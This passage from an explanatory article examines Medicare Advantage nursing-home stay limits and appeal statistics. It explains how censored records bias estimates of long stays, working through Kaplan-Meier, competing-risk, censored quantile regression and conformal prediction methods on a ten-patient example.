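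So a study of patients in the tail would have to identify them on the day payment ended. Someone outside the plan would record which of them still needed daily skilled care, what they could do unaided, and how much longer their clinicians expected recovery to take. The study would then need to track three kinds of outcome that existing studies mostly have not measured.

- Function at 90 days or later. McKnight's Long-Term Care News reports on hip-fracture patients for whom independence typically came at around 28 days of rehabilitation, and some of them may fall short of full recovery if they leave before day 21. Readmission rates wouldn't register that loss.
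- What the patient and family paid or did themselves. Dolores Millam stayed in her facility after her insurer stopped paying, so her medical outcome reflects the care she received and the harm appears in a bill for almost $40,000.
- Where the patient was living. A move into long-term residential care counts as neither a readmission nor a death.

The comparison group matters as much as the measurements. A health plan could assign first review dates at random, say day 14 or day 28, and follow everyone who was still in a facility on day 14, even after they went home. Counting only those who stayed would repeat the selection problem. Researchers could also compare similar patients whose files happened to go to stricter or more lenient reviewers. UnitedHealth and Humana hold most of the data such a study would need.

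So far, direct evidence about patients with disputed discharge dates comes mostly from small studies and interviews. *Challenges and consequences of reduced skilled nursing facility lengths of stay* draws on 70 interviews with staff at 25 facilities, some of whom described discharging people they thought were unsafe at home. Staff see these patients every day, but their employers earn more from longer stays, and interviews can't show how often unsafe discharges happen.

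### Appeals and the "90% error rate"

Appeal records cover the disputed cases that averages miss. The 90 percent figure in the *Lokken* complaint comes from these records and counts only the refusals that patients challenged. Most patients never challenge a refusal, and those who do aren't a random sample of everyone refused care.

The most detailed recent figures come from two reports that the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) released on June 11, 2026. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024 at 19 insurers, which together have 86 percent of Medicare Advantage members. The insurers refused 12 percent of requests. Patients and providers appealed 18 percent of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95 percent of the appealed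 refusals. naviHealth handled half of all requests and refused 14 percent of them, compared with 11 percent when insurers handled requests themselves. Insurers reversed 97 percent of the appealed naviHealth refusals.

These figures can be used to estimate how many refusals were mistaken. Let a be the share of refusals that people appeal and r the share of appeals that succeed. If every successful appeal corrected a mistake and every failed one upheld a sound decision, the mistaken share of all refusals is at least a × r, if no unappealed refusals were mistaken, and at most a × r + (1 − a), if all of them were. With the inspector general's numbers, the range is 17 to 99 percent. The table adds some assumptions between these extremes.

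| Refusals that nobody appealed were mistaken | Mistaken share of all refusals | Mistaken refusals per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17% | 21 |
| A quarter as often as appealed ones | 37% | 44 |
| Half as often | 56% | 67 |
| As often | 95% | 114 |
| Always | 99% | 119 |

The range of possible error rates widens as appeals become rarer. If one refusal in a hundred is appealed and 90 percent of those appealed are reversed, the mistaken share of all refusals could be anywhere from 0.9 to 99.9 percent.

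Some of the strongest cases are probably among the refusals that nobody challenged, because appeals take effort and time. Decisions took six days on average and ten or more in 17 percent of cases, according to LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*. A hospital that needs the bed may send the patient elsewhere instead of waiting, and a patient with no family nearby may never learn how to appeal. The usual argument that few of the unchallenged refusals were mistaken is that people with strong cases appeal and people with weak ones don't bother, which is plausible but leaves out these obstacles.

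Even the lower bound of 17 percent assumes that every reversal means the refusal was wrong. The insurer decides this first stage of appeal, and it may reverse a refusal because new documents arrived or because conceding costs less than arguing. If half the reversals happened for such reasons, the lower bound falls to 9 percent. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 percent of its appealed nursing-home refusals, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. A rate that high could mean that nearly all the refusals were wrong or that UnitedHealth concedes almost any contested case, and either would reflect badly on the first review.

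Reversal rates were much lower for other kinds of care. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* reports that insurers reversed 36 percent of appealed refusals for long-term acute care hospitals. The rate for rehabilitation hospitals was 43 percent, ranging from 14 to 86 percent across insurers, according to ASHE, a society for hospital facility managers. Connole reports that AHIP, the insurers' trade group, has called the inspector general's work flawed.

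In the nursing-home report, individual insurers refused between 0.4 and 23 percent of admission requests, a comparison that doesn't depend on who appeals. Their members' needs can't plausibly differ by a factor of more than 50, so much of that spread must come from how the insurers decide.

The evidence above concerns whether patients get into a facility. Length-of-stay limits determine when they leave, and much less is known about those disputes. An outside contractor hears them first, so the insurer cannot quietly concede. In *Can I Stay, or Must I Go Now?*, Deardorff, Tominaga and colleagues (2026) reviewed 453 admissions to one nonprofit facility in northern California. Forty-seven patients appealed their discharge dates, typically on about day 19, and 11 of them (23 percent) won, about a quarter of the success rate for admission appeals.

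Medicare Advantage members made up 57 percent of the 47 people who appealed, although about 65 percent of the facility's short-stay patients had traditional Medicare. The other 20 people who appealed were in traditional Medicare, where the facility usually sets the date. Staff notes recorded a clinician's concern about the patient's condition in only four cases, and a patient's or family's concern in 28. Deardorff and colleagues think many of these people needed help with meals and washing at home, which Medicare's nursing-home benefit isn't meant to provide.

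Ten of the 36 patients who lost their appeals went back to hospital within 30 days, and none of the 11 who won did. If winning made no difference, all ten readmissions would fall among the losers about one time in 20. However, two of the winners died within 30 days, one of whom had gone home to hospice care, and none of the losers are known to have died in that time. This difference would also occur by chance about one time in 20. The numbers are too small to support a conclusion in either direction, but a study of several thousand appeals with the same measurements could support one.

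### The costs of staying too long

An unneeded day in a nursing home also puts a frail patient at risk. Madrigale, a risk analyst at the patient-safety organization ECRI, cites an earlier inspector general's report in which 22 percent of Medicare patients suffered an adverse event during nursing-home stays of 35 days or less. Some of these events would have happened at home, where people also fall and take the wrong pills. In Rapaport (2015), *Medicare Rule May Needlessly Extend Some Hospital Stays*, Grabowski, one of McGarry's co-authors, says longer hospital stays expose older patients to infection and inactivity. Someone who has recovered enough to cook and climb stairs gets less practice at both in a facility than at home.

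Long stays can also delay care that suits a patient better. In McGarry's data, hospice use jumped when the copayment began, and the researchers suspect that facilities put off end-of-life conversations while they have a financial reason to keep the patient. For someone with weeks to live, this delay is a serious harm, and readmission rates don't measure it.

A person who stays on after recovering may also occupy a bed that someone else needs. AJMC (2025), a managed-care journal, gives the reduced supply of nursing-home beds since the Covid pandemic as one explanation for delayed hospital discharges. It also lists insurers' prior authorization and narrow networks as causes, so strict reviews can keep beds occupied as well as free them. The researchers whose study it covers stress that little rigorous evidence shows how much each cause contributes.

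Medicare's savings from shorter stays are easier to measure than the harm. Werner and colleagues found that one more nursing-home day cost Medicare $591 but raised its total payments over the 90 days after hospital discharge by $396, because savings on later care offset about a third of the cost. Sending 100 of 1,000 patients home a week early would save Medicare about $414,000 in payments to facilities, before counting any added spending on later care. *How Medicare Can Reduce Waste in Post-Acute Care*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), argues that overuse raises spending without improving outcomes.

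Penn LDI raises the possibility that some facilities keep patients longer than they need, until the free days run out. Those extra days are billed, so Medicare can look for them with an audit. A day of care that a patient needed but did not get leaves no bill, so a plan that counts both errors from its claims files will miss this one.

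## Estimating long stays from records that were cut short

Missing days also distort forecasts, because a model fitted to a plan's claims estimates how long patients stayed under the plan's own cut-offs. The error is largest at the upper quantiles. Statisticians have developed methods for incomplete durations since the 1950s, mostly to study survival after a diagnosis, and these methods can recover some of the missing information.

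### Censoring and competing events

Frances Walter spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid to stay in her nursing home after her insurer stopped paying, according to Ross and Herman. Someone without savings might have left that week, and their record would have ended when the payments did. Other patients leave on day 20 to avoid Medicare's copayment, move to another facility, go back to hospital or die.

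Statisticians call a duration censored when they know only that it exceeds some value. For example, if a patient's payment ends on day 20, the time to recovery is censored because the patient will still recover on some later day that the file doesn't show. A competing event rules out the outcome being studied, so a patient who dies on day 20 has no recovery date to estimate.

| What ended the record | Type | What happened to the need |
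|---|---|---|
| Payment stopped too early | Censoring | It continued |
| The patient left to avoid a charge, or ran out of money | Censoring | It continued |
| The patient moved to another facility | Censoring, unless the analyst can join the two records | It continued elsewhere |
| The data file closed while the patient was in bed | Censoring | It continued |
| The patient returned to hospital | Competing event, or an interruption if the patient comes back | It changed |
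| The patient died | Competing event | It ended without recovery |

Censoring can affect most of a data set. *Robust Bayesian Inference for Censored Survival Models* (2025) analyzes 75 hospital stays for major cardiovascular procedures, and 45 of them ended in a transfer to another hospital.

A stay cut short because payment ended can be hard to identify. A patient who goes home on day 20 for that reason may have the same discharge code as one who recovered that day, so an analyst has to look for the written notice that ended payment. Facility records also help because they continue after the insurer's claims stop. In Dolores Millam's case, the claims stopped about two months before she left.

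Recorded and needed stays also differ outside nursing homes. *Artificial Intelligence for Predicting Length of Stay for General Surgery Patients*, a systematic review, notes that the time when a surgical patient is ready to leave probably differs from the exact time of discharge.

### Ten stays worked by hand

Suppose a plan has records of ten similar patients. Their stays, in days, are listed below, and a plus sign marks a stay that ended because payment stopped.

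6, 9, 12, 14+, 17, 20+, 20+, 26, 34, 50

The median of these ten stays is 18.5 days if the three incomplete stays are counted as complete. Dropping those three lowers the median to 17 days, which is a worse estimate because it leaves out people who had already been in care for two or three weeks.

The Kaplan-Meier method, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, counts each patient for as long as their record lasts. For each day when somebody recovers, the analyst calculates the share of patients still under observation who did not recover that day. Multiplying these shares up to a given day gives an estimate of the proportion of all patients who still need care after that day.

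| Day | Still under observation | Recovered that day | Share who continued | Still need care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 12 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 70% |
| 17 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 58% |
| 26 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 39% |
| 34 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 19% |
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The patient who lost payment on day 14 counts in the first three rows and then drops out of the calculation, and the two who lost payment on day 20 drop out after the fourth. The proportion still needing care first falls below half on day 26, so the estimated median is 26 days, more than a week above the face-value figure.

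The statistician Bradley Efron showed that passing each censored patient's weight to the patients who stayed longer gives the same answer. All ten patients start with a weight of 1. The six still in care after day 14 share the weight of the patient censored that day, which gives them 1.17 each. When the two patients with 20-day stays are censored, the last three share their combined weight, which brings them to 1.94 each.

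So the estimate of the upper half of the distribution depends on three people. If the patient who stayed 50 days had lost payment too, the curve would stop at 19 percent and never reach 10. The 0.8 quantile would still be 34 days, but the 0.9 quantile could not be estimated.

### Deaths and returns to hospital

Now suppose that the patient who left on day 12 died. If the analyst treats the death as censoring, the method passes that patient's weight to people who stayed longer, as though the patient would have recovered later. The estimated 0.8 quantile then rises from 34 days to 50.

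*How to handle mortality when investigating length of hospital stay* (Brock, Barnes and colleagues, 2011) works through a similar problem with ten invented pneumonia patients. Five become clinically stable within a week, two die and three are still unstable on day 7. Half become stable, but Kaplan-Meier with the deaths censored gives 57 percent, and leaving out the patients who died gives 62 percent. Leaving them out is also flawed because a doctor admitting a patient doesn't know whether that patient will survive.

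Brock and colleagues recommend the cumulative incidence, the probability that a particular event has happened by a given day when other events can happen first. It gives the correct 50 percent in their example. For each day, the calculation multiplies the share of patients who have neither recovered nor died by that day's rate of recovery, then adds up the results. Its usual form is the Aalen-Johansen estimator, which *Deep Kernel Aalen-Johansen Estimator* (2025) describes as the counterpart of Kaplan-Meier for competing events. In Brock and colleagues' data on older patients with pneumonia, a fifth of the highest-risk group had died in hospital by day 14, and the choice of method changed the discharge curve considerably.

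The error can also be in the opposite direction. *Lessons learned*, an analysis of hospital patients' trajectories, estimated the risk of dying within 30 days at 37 percent when the model ignored discharge as a competing event and at 24 percent when the model accounted for it.

The right calculation depends on the question. A family that wants to know when their mother will be home needs the cumulative incidence of recovery. In the ten-stay example with one death, that is 71 percent by day 34, compared with 78 percent if the analyst censors the death. A payer setting a limit wants to know how long patients need a bed. Someone who dies on day 12 needed one for 12 days, so death and recovery both end the need, and the 0.8 quantile stays at 34 days.

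A return to hospital is harder to classify. If a patient spends eight days in a nursing home, five in hospital and another 20 in the nursing home, a file that lists two separate stays makes the recovery look short. A multi-state model avoids this by tracking patients' moves between the nursing home, hospital and home. It also handles infections correctly. A patient who catches one on day 15 must have stayed at least 15 days, so a model that treats the infection as known at admission will exaggerate its effect. *Bias due to censoring of deaths when calculating extra length of stay* cites earlier research that found substantial bias from this mistake.

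### When the reviewer knows more than the records

Kaplan-Meier estimates length of stay correctly only if, on any given day, patients who lose payment would have needed as much further care as similar patients who keep it. In *Conformalized Survival Analysis*, Candès, Lei and Ren (2021) call the version of this assumption for individual predictions conditionally independent censoring. Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the date observation ends must be unrelated to how long they would have needed care. The three authors consider this a strong assumption, but a common starting point.

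The assumption that censoring is unrelated to recovery time is plausible when a study ends on a fixed date, since a patient who joined a month before the end leaves the data early for reasons unrelated to health. It is much less plausible when a payment review cuts the record short, because the reviewer reads notes that the claims file leaves out. Ross and Herman report that Christina Zitting, a case management director at a Texas hospital, wrote that naviHealth would not approve nursing-home care for patients who could walk 50 feet. Ordinary claims data don't include walking distance. If walking distance affects both the cut-off and the time to recovery, the censoring is informative.

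The direction of the bias depends on what the reviewer noticed. The next table shows two possible sets of needed stays for the three censored patients in the ten-stay example. The plan's records are the same in both cases, so Kaplan-Meier gives a median of 26 days and a 0.9 quantile of 50 days for both.

| What the reviewer noticed | Days the three patients needed | True median | True 0.9 quantile | Kaplan-Meier error |
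|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of recovery | 15, 22, 23 | 19.5 | 34 | Too long |
| Progress had stalled | 40, 55, 60 | 30 | 55 | Too short |

If the reviewers were good at spotting recovery, the face-value median of 18.5 days is closer to the truth than the corrected one. An insurer could fairly object that censoring every stay it ended assumes its reviewers can't recognize a recovered patient. But taking every such stay at face value assumes they never make a mistake. The records don't show how often the reviewers were right, because they contain nothing about the patient after the cut-off.

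One way to handle the problem is to calculate the range of possible answers. The median is 18.5 days if each of the three patients recovered on the day payment stopped, and 30 days if all three needed more than 50 days. It must therefore lie between these values, provided that the patients needed care up to the cut-off. The 0.9 quantile is at least 34 days but has no upper limit. *Assessing the robustness of heterogeneous treatment effects in survival analysis* (2025) develops bounds of this kind for the effects of medical treatments.

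Analysts can get a narrower range by assuming a particular link between the needed stay and the cut-off date. *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (2026) does this with a copula, a formula that combines two distributions into a joint one. An auditor could calculate the 0.9 quantile under both a weak and a strong link, then check whether the proposed limit still makes sense.

### Fitting quantiles to individual patients

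Ordinary quantile regression treats every recorded stay as complete. If payment stopped on day 20 for everyone in the running example, the fitted 0.9 quantile would be 20 days instead of 49.

In the 1980s the econometrician James Powell used the fact that a limit on recorded stays leaves the quantiles below it unchanged. With a limit on day 30, the median recorded stay in the running example is still 20 days, and every quantile above 0.72 is exactly 30. Powell's method fits the smaller of the predicted quantile and the limit to the recorded stays. *An Adapted Loss Function for Censored Quantile Regression* (2017) explains that the method requires a fixed limit that the analyst knows for every patient, including those who left before reaching it. Medicare's 100-day maximum meets this requirement, but a reviewer's decision does not, because nobody knows when the reviewer would have ended payment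 for a woman who went home on day 9.

Stephen Portnoy's method (2003) extends Efron's idea to patients with different characteristics. It splits each censored patient's weight between the cut-off and a point far to the right. In the ten-stay example, the patient who lost payment on day 14 has a two-in-seven chance of finishing by the median, so two sevenths of that patient's weight goes at day 14 when estimating the median. The method works upward from the lowest quantile, updating these shares as it goes. *Quantile calculus and censored regression* (2010) points out that the procedure needs each patient's quantiles to be in the right order, which quantile regression doesn't guarantee. A patient's fitted 0.6 quantile can be shorter than the fitted 0.5 quantile.

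Limin Peng and Yijian Huang (2008) replaced the splitting with a running count. At each quantile, the number of patients who have finished their stay by the predicted day should match the number implied by the lower quantiles and by who was still under observation. The method solves these equations one step at a time over a grid of quantiles, as *Scalable estimation and inference for censored quantile regression process* (2022) describes. That paper also smooths the equations to make the calculation feasible for large data sets. Under conditions that *Comparison of Quantile Regression Curves with Censored Data* (2023) calls mild, the estimates converge on the true quantiles as the sample grows. Both this method and Portnoy's rely on a linear formula at every quantile below the target, so a poor fit for short stays can distort the estimates for long ones.

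Survival models estimate the whole curve of patients still in care:

- The Cox model multiplies a shared daily rate of leaving by a factor for each patient. The factor has to stay the same throughout the stay, which is doubtful if, say, living alone hardly matters in week one and decides everything in week five.
- Accelerated failure time models treat a patient's characteristics as stretching or shrinking the whole stay and usually assume a shape for the distribution, such as the lognormal in the running example. They can give a 0.9 quantile even where no records reach that far, but it is only as good as the assumed shape.
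- A random survival forest repeatedly divides patients into small groups, estimates a curve in each group and averages the results. It can capture complicated patterns, but a group with heavy censoring may have no patients left at the upper quantiles.

The forests' results also depend on how the analyst adjusts for censoring. *Targeted tuning of random forests for quantile estimation and prediction intervals* (2025) compared three ways of tuning them on data with 10 and 30 percent censoring. One gave upper quantiles that were slightly too low, and its intervals contained too few of the actual durations on average. The other two gave upper quantiles that were too high, so their intervals met the target.

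Reweighting can work with any of these models. The analyst estimates each patient's chance of remaining uncensored and weights each completed stay by one divided by that chance, so a stay with a one-in-four chance counts as four. *Conformal Survival Bands for Risk Screening under Right-Censoring* (2025) credits the technique to James Robins and Andrea Rotnitzky in the early 1990s. In the ten-stay example, the 26-day patient had a 51 percent chance of avoiding both the day-14 and day-20 cut-offs and counts as 1.94 patients, the same as in Efron's calculation.

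The weights become unstable when few long stays are recorded to their end. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Crossing Deep Quantile Regression for Distributional Survival Prediction*, found this in a breast cancer data set with 1,904 patients. After reweighting, the observed deaths provided only as much information as about 35 percent as many equally weighted deaths, because a few late deaths had very large weights. Capping the largest weights raised the coverage of their 80 percent intervals from 72–78 percent to 80–82 percent.

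### Cut-offs that leave no long stays to learn from

Reweighting fails completely if the records of all similar patients were cut short. *Nonparametric Regression Discontinuity Designs with Survival Outcomes* (2026) states formally that every kind of patient must have some minimum chance of remaining uncensored past the day of interest. Shorter durations can still be estimated. If a plan never ends payment before day 14, its records are good enough to estimate any quantile that patients reach by then, up to about 0.3 in the running example.

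If the plan stops paying for every such patient on day 20, its records show that half of them finish by then but not how long the rest would need. Suppose the rest recover at a steady daily rate. If they need another 10 days on average, the 0.9 quantile is day 36. If they need another 40, it is day 84. The records would be identical in both cases, so more data of the same kind can't distinguish between them. Holmes and Marandon (2024) point out in *Two-sided conformalized survival analysis* that when observation ends at the same time for everyone, infinity is the only upper bound that is valid for every possible distribution.

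A lognormal model fitted to the first 20 days would still give an estimate of 49 days. That is correct in the running example because the invented stays are lognormal, but with real patients nobody could check the estimate.

A plan that ended payment strictly on a date calculated from recorded characteristics would avoid informative censoring, since the date would depend on nothing else, but it would have no records of similar patients who stayed longer. Reviewers who use their judgment leave some long stays in the data, but their judgment makes those stays hard to interpret. Christine Huberty, a lawyer in Wisconsin, told Ross and Herman that her Medicare Advantage clients rarely stay more than 14 days before refusals begin. Her clients come to her because of disputes, so most members may stay longer, but the records would be thinnest for cases like theirs.

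To estimate the upper quantiles, an analyst needs data on stays that continued past the cut-off. There are four possible sources, and each has its own bias.

- **Plans without the limit.** The long stays that a strict plan cuts off may be visible in the records of a more lenient one. The comparison works only if the two plans' members are alike, which is hard to confirm from claims.
- **Successful appeals.** A patient who wins keeps the bed, and the record continues. But winners probably had the strongest cases, so their stays are likely to overstate what other patients needed. They are also scarce. Only 11 patients won at the California facility that Deardorff and colleagues studied.
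- **Traditional Medicare.** Its 100-day maximum is well past the 0.9 quantile in the running example. But the copayment shortens some recorded stays, and payment by the day may lengthen others. Patients whose copayments Medicaid or other insurance covers would be a better sample.
- **Deliberately extended stays.** A plan could exempt a random group of patients from its limit and pay until an independent clinician finds that they no longer need skilled care. This is the cleanest source because the exemption has nothing to do with recovery.

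Exempting one patient in ten would give only a rough estimate of the 0.9 quantile. Out of 1,000 admissions like those in the running example, about 50 exempt patients would still need care after day 20, and the estimate would usually fall between 41 and 66 days. If the plan exempted all 1,000, the range would be 46 to 53 days. The smaller exemption would add about 940 days of care, all of which the patients needed.

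### How recent models handle the longest stays

The most detailed recent tests of censored quantiles concern survival, not lengths of stay. Huang and colleagues fit several quantiles together, using a model that predicts the lowest quantile and then adds gaps that can't be negative, which keeps the quantiles in order. When they fitted a separate neural network for each quantile, 18 percent of patients on average had at least one pair of quantiles in the wrong order. In a data set of 144 patients, 46 percent did.

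Their method had the lowest average pinball loss on all six medical data sets they tried. On the largest, which covers 8,873 seriously ill hospital patients, its loss was about 10 percent lower than a random survival forest's. In simulations, the method did better than the forest mainly when durations were skewed, as lengths of stay are. When durations were symmetric, the forest was slightly better in eight of nine settings. Linear censored quantile regression was among the worst three of 13 methods on five of the six data sets.

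The method assumes that censoring is unrelated to patients' characteristics and outcomes. Payment reviews would violate this assumption because insurers base their decisions on diagnosis and function. The main interval results also count stays that fall above and below the interval together, so an 80 percent interval with good coverage could still have both limits set too low.

*Isotonic Survival Regression* (Jain, Zhang and Bates, 2026) instead corrects a finished model. The method starts with a Cox model whose patient factor comes from a neural network. For each patient and day, it compares predicted with observed exits and adjusts the survival curve, using a second model of when censoring occurs. It then smooths the adjusted curves so that none rises over time and patients with higher predicted risk always have lower survival. In theory, the result is correct with enough data if either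 the survival model or the censoring model is right. Both routes require conditionally independent censoring, so neither can correct for a reviewer's use of information that the model lacks.

They tested the method on about 10,000 cancer patients, predicting how long each would live without the disease getting worse. At the 0.9 quantile, the loss fell from 580 to 504 for a model based on pathology reports and from 739 to 696 for one based on gene activity. The margins of error overlap in both comparisons. At the median, the method helped one model slightly and hurt the other. A simpler version that only reweighted uncensored patients raised the gene-activity model's loss at the 0.9 quantile to 797.

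For nursing homes, the smoothing step requires a single score that ranks patients correctly throughout the stay, and such a score might not exist. Suppose patients with one condition usually leave either in the first week or after two months, while patients with another nearly all leave in the third week. A larger share of the first group has left by day 7, but a smaller share by day 30, so no single ranking is correct on both days.

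Studies that predict length of stay itself usually take the recorded stay as the truth. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction via Bayesian Uncertainty Weighting for Hierarchical Healthcare Data* (Amiri Shahbazi, Baheri and Azadeh-Fard, 2026) used 61,538 admissions to 3,793 US hospitals in 2019, with a median stay of 3 days and a mean of 4.9. After adjustment on held-out cases, its 95 percent intervals contained the recorded stay 95.0 percent of the time overall, but 81.7 percent of the time for the fifth of patients whose stays were hardest to predict. Widening the intervals for uncertain cases raised coverage in that group to 90.9 percent and lowered overall coverage to 94.3 percent.

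Their unadjusted statistical model did far worse, with 14.1 percent coverage. Its intervals were less than a day wide, as one would expect if they reflected uncertainty about the average but left out most of the variation between patients. The 95.0 percent intervals were about 16 days wide for everyone, so for a predicted stay of 3 days the interval would run from 5 days before admission to day 11. These intervals easily covered most patients but were too narrow for many with the least predictable stays.

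Other recent models also have trouble with the longest stays. *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model* reports a median error of 3.0 days at an Italian hospital for predictions based on a model trained on US records. The errors grew with the length of the stay, and predictions for the very longest stays tended to be too high. *Predicting days alive and out of hospital using ordinal-binning gradient-boosting regression* (2026) predicts how many of the 90 days after treatment a patient spends alive and at home, which puts deaths and long hospital stays on one scale. All four models it compares did well for patients who spent most of that time at home, but two could not predict the low values. For two example patients who had 0 and 20 such days, three of the four models predicted too many.

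Average scores can hide these failures. *Benchmarking Classical, Machine Learning, and Bayesian Survival Models for Clinical Prediction* (2025) compares six survival models for the hospital stays of COVID-19 patients. Two versions of the Cox model had the lowest absolute and squared errors, but neither score shows how many patients stayed longer than a predicted upper quantile. Robust methods, which limit the influence of extreme cases, pose a similar risk. In the cardiovascular data with 45 transfers, two young patients had exceptionally long stays. Reducing their influence may give a better estimate of how age affects a typical stay, but a payer estimating the 0.9 quantile needs to know how often such patients occur.

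## Calibrating an upper bound with conformal prediction

Even with complete records, a fitted 0.9 quantile can be too short for more than one new patient in ten. Suppose an analyst has ten past patients and uses the ninth-shortest stay as the estimate, since nine of the ten stays were no longer than that. The ten stays divide the possible durations into 11 gaps, and a new patient's stay is equally likely to fall in any of them if the patient comes from the same population. Nine of the gaps lie below the estimate, so the chance that the new patient's stay is no longer than the estimate is 9 in 11, or 82 percent.

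A model with many inputs can have the same problem even on a large data set, because few past patients closely resemble any new patient. In *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019), Romano, Patterson and Candès used two kinds of quantile model to produce 90 percent intervals on 11 public data sets. On average, the neural networks' intervals contained 88.5 percent of new outcomes and the random forests' contained 92.6 percent. They also cite work in which neural networks' 95 percent intervals had coverage well below 50 percent under some settings.

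Conformal prediction corrects these errors by measuring how far off the model's predictions are for patients outside its training data. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others developed the method from the late 1990s onward.

### The algorithm and its proof

The version for a 90 percent upper bound has five steps:

1. Split the past patients at random into a training group and a calibration group of 99.
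2. Fit a 0.9 quantile model to the training group only.
3. For each calibration patient, subtract the predicted 0.9 quantile from the actual stay. This difference is the patient's score, which is positive if the patient stayed longer than predicted.
4. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest.
5. Add that number of days to the prediction for each new patient.

Suppose the model's predictions were too short, and 14 of the 99 calibration patients stayed longer than predicted instead of the expected ten or so. The 85 smallest scores are zero or negative, and the next five are 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 days. The 90th smallest is 6, so a new patient with a prediction of 31 days gets an upper bound of 37, and one with a prediction of 49 gets 55. If the predictions had been too long, the 90th score would be negative and the upper bounds would be below the predictions.

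The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 99 calibration patients and the new patient is equally likely. The model depends only on the training group, so the 100 scores are exchangeable too. If no two scores are equal, the new patient's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The new patient's length of stay is within the bound exactly when that score is among the 90 smallest, so the probability is 90/100. Ties can only raise this probability.

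The argument does not depend on the model's accuracy. A model that predicted zero days for everyone would still produce a valid bound, equal to the 90th smallest of the 99 calibration stays, or about 49 days for every patient in the running example. The benefit of a better model is that it gives shorter bounds to patients who will recover quickly.

With n calibration patients, the bound uses the score ranked 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. The 90th score is enough with 99 patients, but with 100 it would guarantee only 90/101, or 89.1 percent, coverage. With eight patients, the formula calls for a ninth score, which doesn't exist, so the method gives no finite bound.

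The 90 percent is an average over possible calibration groups. The true coverage of any one bound varies around 90 percent, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points for 99 calibration patients and about 1 point for 999. The 90 percent is also an average over all kinds of patients, so the bound can fail much more often for some kinds, as the next section discusses.

### Letting the width differ between patients

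An older form of conformal prediction starts from a central estimate and adds and subtracts the same number of days for everyone. The resulting interval is too wide for a patient recovering from a routine operation and too narrow for one with a severe stroke. Amiri Shahbazi and colleagues' 95 percent intervals had this drawback, because they were about 16 days wide for every hospital patient.

Conformalized quantile regression starts with a range between two fitted quantiles, such as the 0.05 and the 0.95. Each calibration patient's score is the number of days by which the actual stay falls outside that patient's range, or a negative number if it falls inside. The analyst takes the score at the usual rank and moves both ends of every range outward by that amount. If the model predicts a range of 12 to 28 days for one patient and 10 to 75 for another, a correction of 3 days produces ranges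 of 9 to 31 and 7 to 78. The second is still more than three times as wide because the model estimated more variation in stays among patients like the second.

This approach gave the shortest intervals in the comparison by Romano and colleagues. The table shows their results with neural networks, averaged over the 11 data sets. Widths are multiples of each data set's average outcome.

| Method | Average width | Coverage rate |
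|---|---|---|
| Same width for everyone | 2.16 | 89.92% |
| Width scaled by the predicted size of the error | 1.81 | 89.95% |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 1.40 | 90.05% |
| Quantile model without calibration | 1.49 | 88.51% |

A 90 percent interval may still be a poor basis for a payment limit, because all the patients it misses could be ones who stay longer than its upper end. Calibrating the two ends separately prevents this but widens the average interval from 1.40 to 1.58. The five-step algorithm above is the part of this method that calibrates the upper end.

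The calibration adds the same number of days to every prediction, which can be a crude correction when stays are skewed. An analyst could instead use the ratio of actual to predicted stay as the score. If the 90th smallest ratio were 1.15, a 20-day prediction would become 23 days and a 60-day prediction would become 69 days. The proof still holds because it depends only on the ranks of the scores.

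### Why a lower bound is the easy side

So far we have assumed that we know how long each calibration patient needed to stay. If the analyst uses recorded stays instead, the method achieves its coverage rate for recorded stays. If nobody in the running example stays past day 30 because payment stops then, the calibrated upper bound is 30 days, although 28 percent of patients need longer.

A lower bound remains valid despite the same error, as long as patients do not stay longer than they need to. The recorded stay is then never longer than the needed one, so if 90 percent of recorded stays last at least eight days, at least 90 percent of needed stays do too.

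The ten stays from the previous section were 6, 9, 12, 14+, 17, 20+, 20+, 26, 34 and 50 days, with a plus sign where payment ended before recovery. A lower bound of ten days can be checked for every patient, since two recovered sooner and eight needed at least that long. For an upper bound of 34 days, six patients recovered in time, one needed longer, and the other three could have done either, so the bound's coverage among these ten patients is between 60 and 90 percent.

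Candès and colleagues used the same reasoning to check their bounds on real data, where the lower and upper limits on the coverage rate were nearly equal. They studied lower bounds for survival, as most researchers in this field do, because doctors often want a cautious estimate of how long a patient will live. A payment limit depends instead on the upper end of the distribution.

### Lower bounds from censored records

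A lower bound calibrated on recorded stays is valid but can be much too low. If patients recover at a steady daily rate and lose payment at the same rate, the best lower bound on the recorded stay is half the best lower bound on the needed stay. Candès and colleagues prove that no method can do better without further assumptions, even if censoring is independent of the outcome among patients with the same characteristics, because any lower bound valid for all such distributions is also a lower bound on the recorded stay.

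The method requires an estimate of how censoring works. The analyst picks a cutoff, say 14 days, and keeps only the calibration patients who would have been observed for at least that long, even if they recovered sooner. For these patients, the shorter of the needed stay and 14 days is known. They may differ from the full calibration group, so each patient gets a weight of one divided by the estimated chance of being observed for 14 days. Conformal prediction with these weights gives a lower bound on the shorter of the two, and therefore on the needed stay.

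The bound is doubly robust: it is approximately valid if the analyst estimates either the censoring or the outcome quantiles well. If the censoring estimates are accurate, the resulting weights make the calibration group represent all patients. If the quantiles are accurate instead, one patient in ten of every kind falls below the predicted 0.1 quantile, so wrong weights don't change the correction much. In both cases, the recorded characteristics must explain any link between censoring and outcome.

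Candès and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with a 90 percent coverage target. They used 200 data sets for each of four designs, with 3,000 patients per data set for fitting and calibration. The Cox model, an accelerated failure time model, censored random forests and the Powell, Portnoy and Peng-Huang quantile methods all missed the target in most cases. Calibrating on recorded times gave coverage well above the target, and the weighted method gave coverage very close to it.

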